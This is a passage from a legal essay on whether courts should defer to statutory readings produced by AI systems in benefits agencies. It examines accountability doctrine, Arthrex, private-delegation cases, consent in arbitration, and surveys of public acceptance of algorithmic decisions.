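A case from Brazil illustrates the third step. *The Death of the Legal Author* (Rabanos and Spaić, 2026) describes how a city councillor in Porto Alegre typed a 49-word prompt into ChatGPT in 2023 and within seconds received a complete draft law with justifications. He did not disclose its origin, and the 35-member council adopted it. The councillors' votes made the text law, and their constituents can blame them for it whoever or whatever wrote the first draft. A Massachusetts state senator who used ChatGPT to help write a bill made the same point in a clause attributing any errors to "its human authors".

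Adopting a text is easier than adopting a reading, though. The councillors could see the words they were voting for, and left their meaning for others to work out later. The official who signs a refusal letter sees one reading applied to one claimant. Unless she knows another reading was available, she has adopted the refusal without choosing between the readings.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the first two steps. The first may prove too much, because agency heads never see most of what their staff decide. The second assumes that officials adopt readings one at a time.

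### What agency heads never read

*Chevron's Nondelegation Doctrine* (Barron and Kagan, 2001) cites a scholar who measured the library shelf space that agency publications filled. The Internal Revenue Service's formal regulations took up about a foot, and its rulings and similar publications nearly twenty feet. The Federal Aviation Administration had two inches of rules and more than forty feet of technical guidance. Staff write most of this guidance without the head of the agency taking part. If accountability supports deference only when an answerable person made the choice, it never supported deference to most of what agencies said.

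Barron and Kagan, then law professors, accepted that consequence and based a rule on it. They were responding to *United States v. Mead Corp.* (2001), a dispute over whether imported day planners were "bound diaries" and therefore subject to duty. The Customs Service had ruled on this by letter, and 46 customs offices could issue such letters. The Supreme Court refused to give the ruling *Chevron* deference, mainly because the Customs Service had not used a formal procedure. Barron and Kagan agreed with the result but thought courts should ask who made the decision instead of how it was made.

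Most statutes give power to a named official, such as the secretary of a department. Under Barron and Kagan's rule, a court would defer to a reading only if that official issued it in her own name, after she or her close advisers had meaningfully reviewed it. Any other reading would get weight under *Skidmore* only to the extent that it was persuasive. She could not adopt her staff's decisions in advance, because nobody would have reviewed them, and she could not earn deference by endorsing them once they were final. Vague approval would not be enough either. Barron and Kagan cite a case in which a commission called a subordinate judge's decision "substantially correct", and an appeals court held that this did not make the decision the commission's own.

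They justified the rule mainly by accountability. Career staff tend to resist political influence, and are proud of it, which makes them hardly more answerable to the public than judges. The named official usually owes her job to the President and the Senate, testifies before Congress and gets far more attention from the press.

An incident at the end of the Clinton administration shows why a senior official's signature matters. A company asked the federal workplace safety agency for a legal interpretation, and the agency replied by letter that its standards applied to home offices. The letter caused an uproar in the press and in Congress when it appeared online. The Secretary of Labor pointed out that her office had never received the letter for review, and the head of the agency blamed a breakdown in internal clearance. Neither could have escaped blame so easily if they had signed it. Barron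 and Kagan concluded that senior officials would rarely sign what they had not read, because a signature exposes them to blame and gains them only some extra deference in cases that may never reach a court.

That conclusion now looks optimistic. Robodebt's senior officials and ministers signed documents without asking obvious questions, and an official who signs machine-drafted readings can still try to blame the machine. Barron and Kagan did allow for abuse, and thought a court might investigate an official who had signed hundreds of opinion letters in a short time. By that standard, a court could surely investigate an agency head whose name appeared on 20,000 machine-drafted refusals a year.

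The Supreme Court never adopted their rule, but the rule shows that accepting the first step does not require courts to defer to every staff decision. The head of an agency is accountable, in Bovens's sense, for what her staff decide, because Congress can question her about it and the President can dismiss her for it. But a judge need not treat each of those decisions as her considered policy. Mrs Hale may therefore be entitled to an answer from the head of the agency about a reading even if no court owes that reading any deference.

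### Answering for a whole class of readings

Defenders of AI interpreters have a good reply to the second step. The head of the agency can choose the model, instruct it, check samples of its output and reverse the results she disagrees with, even though she cannot adopt 20,000 readings individually. The head of a tax authority similarly answers for millions of assessments that nobody senior has seen. On this view, the agency head makes one large choice, and each letter merely applies it.

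The strength of this reply depends on what she decided. Suppose she instructs the system that a claimant does not live alone if another adult regularly sleeps at the address. She has then chosen the strict reading, and the system only has to determine whether another adult regularly sleeps there. A court has as much reason to defer to her reading as it would if she had given the same instruction to human caseworkers.

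If she only tells the system to apply the statute correctly, she has chosen an interpreter but left the choice of reading to it. She should answer for picking a bad interpreter, as a President answers for a bad appointment. But she has not decided whether the supplement should be cheaper or more generous, and accountability was supposed to be the court's reason for respecting that decision.

Many real cases would fall between these. Perhaps she gives the general instruction, learns from a sample six months later that the system refuses people in Mrs Hale's position, considers the generous reading and decides to leave things as they are. The strict reading becomes hers that day, after Mrs Hale got her letter, and Barron and Kagan would not let her adopt it retrospectively. Alexander Hamilton drew a similar line in 1792, when he was Secretary of the Treasury and wanted customs officers to follow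 his instructions. He told them that "the responsibility for a wrong construction rests with the head of the department", provided the construction came from him.

This reply concedes the original argument, since the deference still goes to the official and never to the AI, but it makes the deference much easier to earn. If a year's 20,000 refusals raise 40 different questions about what the statute means, the head of the agency has to make only 40 decisions to adopt the readings as her own.

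### Helpers who answer to nobody

American courts have had to decide how much control a superior needs over people who exercise public power without answering to the public. In *United States v. Arthrex, Inc.* (2021), the Supreme Court considered a case in which three administrative patent judges had declared a patent on a surgical device invalid. The Secretary of Commerce appointed these judges without the Senate's approval, and nobody above them in the executive branch could review their decisions. The patent office's Director, whom the Senate does confirm, had to cancel the patent even if he disagreed with them.

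The government defended this arrangement with a version of the class-control reply. It said the Director could assign a case to judges who shared his views, call it off if he heard that an unwelcome ruling was coming, or arrange a rehearing before a panel he had packed. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for a majority of five, answered, "That is not the solution. It is the problem." The Director would get the result he wanted without taking responsibility for it, and the parties would get neither an impartial panel of experts nor an open decision by someone accountable. An agency head who picked a model because it read benefit rules strictly, and then told claimants that the model had decided, would avoid responsibility in the same way.

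Justice Clarence Thomas (2021) thought the Director had ample control, in a dissent that three other justices, including Kagan, joined in large part. The Director set the judges' pay and procedures, issued binding policy directions and worked examples, decided which earlier rulings counted as precedent, and could take a judge off a case without giving a reason. A careful agency has similar powers over a model, and they probably shape results more than an occasional reversal would. But the majority is more persuasive on accountability, because none of these powers changes a decision the panel has already issued.

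The Supreme Court's remedy was to give the Director the power to review the judges' decisions, though he did not have to review all of them. Such a power can mean little in practice. When the case went back, the post of Director was vacant, and an official whom the Senate had not confirmed for it denied Arthrex's request for a review.

An AI system is not an officer of the United States, so the constitutional rule in *Arthrex* does not cover it directly, and the majority limited its decision to officials who judge cases. The reasoning still helps with the benefits agency, because under it a superior who can reverse a decision is answerable for letting it stand, even if she never looked at it. This kind of accountability has a lower threshold than deference. The patent system treats them separately, since the appeals court reviews the patent judges' legal conclusions afresh whatever the Director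 does.

The law on private helpers supports the same conclusion. American telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidises service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. A private company, the Universal Service Administrative Company, estimates how much the fund will need, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the estimates to set the contribution rate. Challengers argued that the FCC had handed government power to a private body. SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* records that the Supreme Court rejected this argument in June 2025 by six votes to three, because the FCC had kept all decision-making authority and relied on the company only for non-binding advice. Kagan's majority opinion described the company as "broadly subordinate" and the FCC as "the final authority", according to HWG's *Supreme Court Rules That Universal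 Service Fund Satisfies Non-Delegation Test, Is Constitutional* (2025).

According to the legal archive Oyez, the company is subordinate to the FCC in that the commission appoints its board, approves its budget, and reviews its figures, revising them where necessary. Yet under the FCC's rules, the company's projections count as approved if the commission does nothing for 14 days, and the appeals court that had ruled against the scheme complained that the commission hardly ever changed them. An agency could easily end up approving an AI's readings in the same way, by not objecting.

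Silence is less worrying for the phone fund because the company forecasts revenues and costs, which somebody can later compare with the actual figures. The FCC's rules also forbid the company to make policy or interpret unclear provisions of the statute, and require it to ask the commission for guidance when it meets one. The benefits agency could impose the same rule on its system and have it refer the meaning of "live alone" to a higher authority. But the system would first have to identify the phrase as unclear, and nothing in its draft refusal indicated that it had.

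In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), Cary Coglianese and David Lehr applied this body of law to software and concluded that agencies could use machine learning widely without breaking it. When Congress delegates power to an agency, it must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. Coglianese and Lehr pointed out that a machine-learning system needs a goal stated with mathematical precision, which is more guidance than most officials get. Courts distrust delegation to private parties largely because those parties have interests of their own. An algorithm has none, and Coglianese and Lehr considered it closer to a measuring instrument than to a delegate.

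Their argument works well for the systems of that time, which predicted, for example, which factories were likely to be breaking pollution rules. It works less well for a language model that an agency instructs in ordinary English. "Apply the statute correctly" is not a precise goal when the dispute is about what the statute means. The model may have no interests, but the company that sells it wants the agency to renew the contract.

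### What real control would take

For the head of the benefits agency to answer for the system's readings as a class, she would need at least four powers. Each can be tested:

| Power | What it requires | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the choice | The system reports each disputed phrase it had to interpret and how many claims turned on it | Plant files that turn on such phrases and count how many it reports |
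| Settling the choice | She decides the question and the system follows her decision | Rerun old files under the new instruction and count the changed results |
| Undoing the choice | She can reverse refusals already sent, and reopen similar ones | Measure how long it takes to repay everyone affected |
| Leaving | The agency can carry on without this supplier | Run one office without the system for a month |

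Random samples are a poor way to see the choice, because they miss rare problems and because the relevant cases may go unnoticed even when they are sampled. Suppose that 600 of the 20,000 refusals depend on overnight guests. If the head's staff read 200 refusals chosen at random, they can expect to find about six of these, but the six may not stand out, since each letter is defensible by itself. It would be more useful for the system to decide every refused claim again on the most generous defensible reading and send her staff those where the result changes.

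The second power is also less certain with a model than it seems. If she switches to the generous reading and the agency reruns the 600 files, all of them should become awards. If only 540 do, her instruction determines the outcome in 90% of the cases, and something nobody chose still determines it in the other 60. Human caseworkers also ignore instructions, but the agency can ask them why.

When Mrs Hale's letter went out, the head of the agency had none of the first three powers in any useful form. The software company had written the instructions, nobody had a list of the questions the system was settling, and nobody had looked for other claimants in the same position. The agency head could presumably have reversed the refusal if someone had brought it to her, so she can be held accountable for it by the standard in *Arthrex*, but a court would have no reason to treat the refusal as her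 policy.

If the agency acquired these powers, the official who chose the strict reading could tell a tribunal when she chose it, what she knew about its effects and why she preferred it. Where Congress has given her the choice and she has followed the required procedure, the court should defer to her choice just as it would if no AI had been involved.

One official can properly consider only a limited number of questions. The first American patent board, in 1790, consisted of the Secretary of State, the Secretary of War and the Attorney General. Thomas Jefferson, who did most of the work, admitted that lack of time had forced him to give "undue & uninformed opinions" on valuable rights, and Congress abolished the board after three years. An agency head with good advisers can probably manage forty questions a year. If the system reported 4,000, she would be approving them without considering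 each one, and her answers to the tribunal would be no better than the caseworker's.

### Agreeing to be bound

People sometimes accept a reading because they agreed to accept it, rather than because the interpreter is expert or accountable. Arbitration depends on such agreements. In *Oxford Health Plans LLC v. Sutter* (2013), an arbitrator had decided that a contract between a doctor and a health insurer allowed the doctor to bring claims on behalf of other doctors too. The insurer thought this was plainly wrong. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether it was, because the parties had bargained for the arbitrator's interpretation. Justice Kagan wrote, "The arbitrator's construction holds, however good, bad, or ugly." That is more deference than *Chevron* ever gave an agency, even though arbitrators answer to no voters and courts will overrule them only for things like corruption or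 exceeding their powers under the contract.

Arbel and Hoffman suggest extending this freedom to AI. They think courts can weigh a model's prediction of a missing term as ordinary evidence, which the other side may contest. To prevent each side from shopping for a model whose prediction favors it, the parties could choose one in the contract with a "Choice of Model" clause, as many contracts already choose which state's law will apply.

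Such a clause would have to be fairly detailed. A dairy and a supermarket that wanted a model to settle what "delivery by Friday" means would need to name the version, since two versions from one developer have given opposite answers about the same prenuptial agreement. They would also need to fix the wording of the question, say how many times to ask it, and decide whether the answer binds them or only counts as evidence. Because the developer might withdraw the named version before the contract ends, they would need to name a substitute too. A supermarket with a large legal department could test the contract on several models before signing and propose the one that favoured it. The dairy could do the same, but a customer who clicks "I agree" will not test any models first.

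The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit body that administers private disputes, introduced an AI arbitrator in November 2025, at first for construction cases decided on documents alone. Both sides must opt in. The system summarises their claims, lets them check that it has understood them, and drafts an award with reasons. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and signs it. The parties have therefore consented to a person who uses an AI. The doubts about hurried review in Nevada also apply here, but less strongly, because either party can refuse the arrangement. The parties in *LaPaglia v. Valve* had no such choice if, as the customer alleged, the arbitrator used ChatGPT without asking them.

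Consent justifies deferring to a model's reading of a contract because the contract belongs to the parties. They could have written the missing term themselves, and they can still change it if both agree. If they prefer to let a model fill the gap, or to toss a coin, they bear most of the harm from a bad answer.

None of this is true of the statute that governs Mrs Hale's supplement. She and the caseworker cannot amend it by agreement. She did not choose the agency's system, and a consent box on the claim form would not make much difference, because she cannot get the supplement from anybody else and may not be able to manage without it. Even if she consented freely, her consent would not bind the taxpayers who pay for the benefit or the next claimant with a son who works shifts. If every claimant could pick a model, the phrase would mean different things for different people, which a single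 reading was supposed to prevent.

Congress could consent on everyone's behalf by naming a model in the statute. That would delegate power to the model, and somebody would still have to answer for how it was used. A smaller role for consent is easier to defend. The agency could offer claimants a quick decision from the system, with the right to have an official consider the claim afresh if they were unhappy with the result. Someone who accepted would risk a few days' delay but keep her right to a decision by an accountable person.

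### Whether people accept the result

Some researchers have asked whether the public would see AI decisions as legitimate. If most people did, it might seem pedantic to insist that an official make the choice.

Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia ran two experiments for *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), in which Americans read about legal proceedings and rated how fair they were. The researchers varied whether the judge was a human or an AI, whether the person affected got a hearing, and how easy the decision was to understand. Participants rated human judges as fairer overall. A hearing and an understandable decision raised the AI's ratings, and an AI judge with them could be rated about as fair as a human judge without them. The preference for humans seemed to come mostly from a belief that human judges would be more accurate and thorough, and less from a feeling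 that only a human could understand the person's point of view. If so, the preference may fade as people get used to more capable systems.

In *Perceptions of Justice by Algorithms* (2023), Gizem Yalcin and colleagues reported two experiments with a total of 1,822 participants. Participants accepted that an algorithmic judge would be cheaper and faster, but they trusted a human judge more and were more willing to take a case to one. They trusted the algorithm especially little when a case was emotionally complicated, rather than technically complicated or simple. Mrs Hale's claim involves questions about how much help she needs at night and why her son sleeps in her spare room, though it looks simple on paper.

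In a 2020 study of political decisions in the European Union, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich told 572 people that politicians, an AI system, or both together would make the decisions. Participants thought that politicians alone gave citizens the most say. They rated the quality of the process and results no lower when politicians worked with AI than when politicians decided alone. They tended to regard decisions by the AI alone as illegitimate.

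These results are roughly what a supporter of the adoption argument would hope for, since people seem content for officials to use AI but object when it replaces them. But the participants were reacting to short descriptions of invented cases, and none had lost any money. All three studies are also several years old, and more than a billion people have since started using AI, so attitudes may well have changed.

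Newer surveys would not settle the question either, because they would measure whether people accept a decision, not whether people have good reason to accept it. In the mixed condition of Starke and Lünich's experiment, participants had only the researchers' word that the politicians were taking part. Mrs Hale's letter carries a caseworker's signature, and a survey might well find that claimants regard such letters as legitimate, even though nobody had weighed the two readings. An agency could raise its score by improving the tone of its letters. Many Australians paid their Robodebt bills even though the debts were unlawful. Acceptance still has practical value, because people who think a procedure is unfair are less likely to cooperate with it and more likely to appeal.
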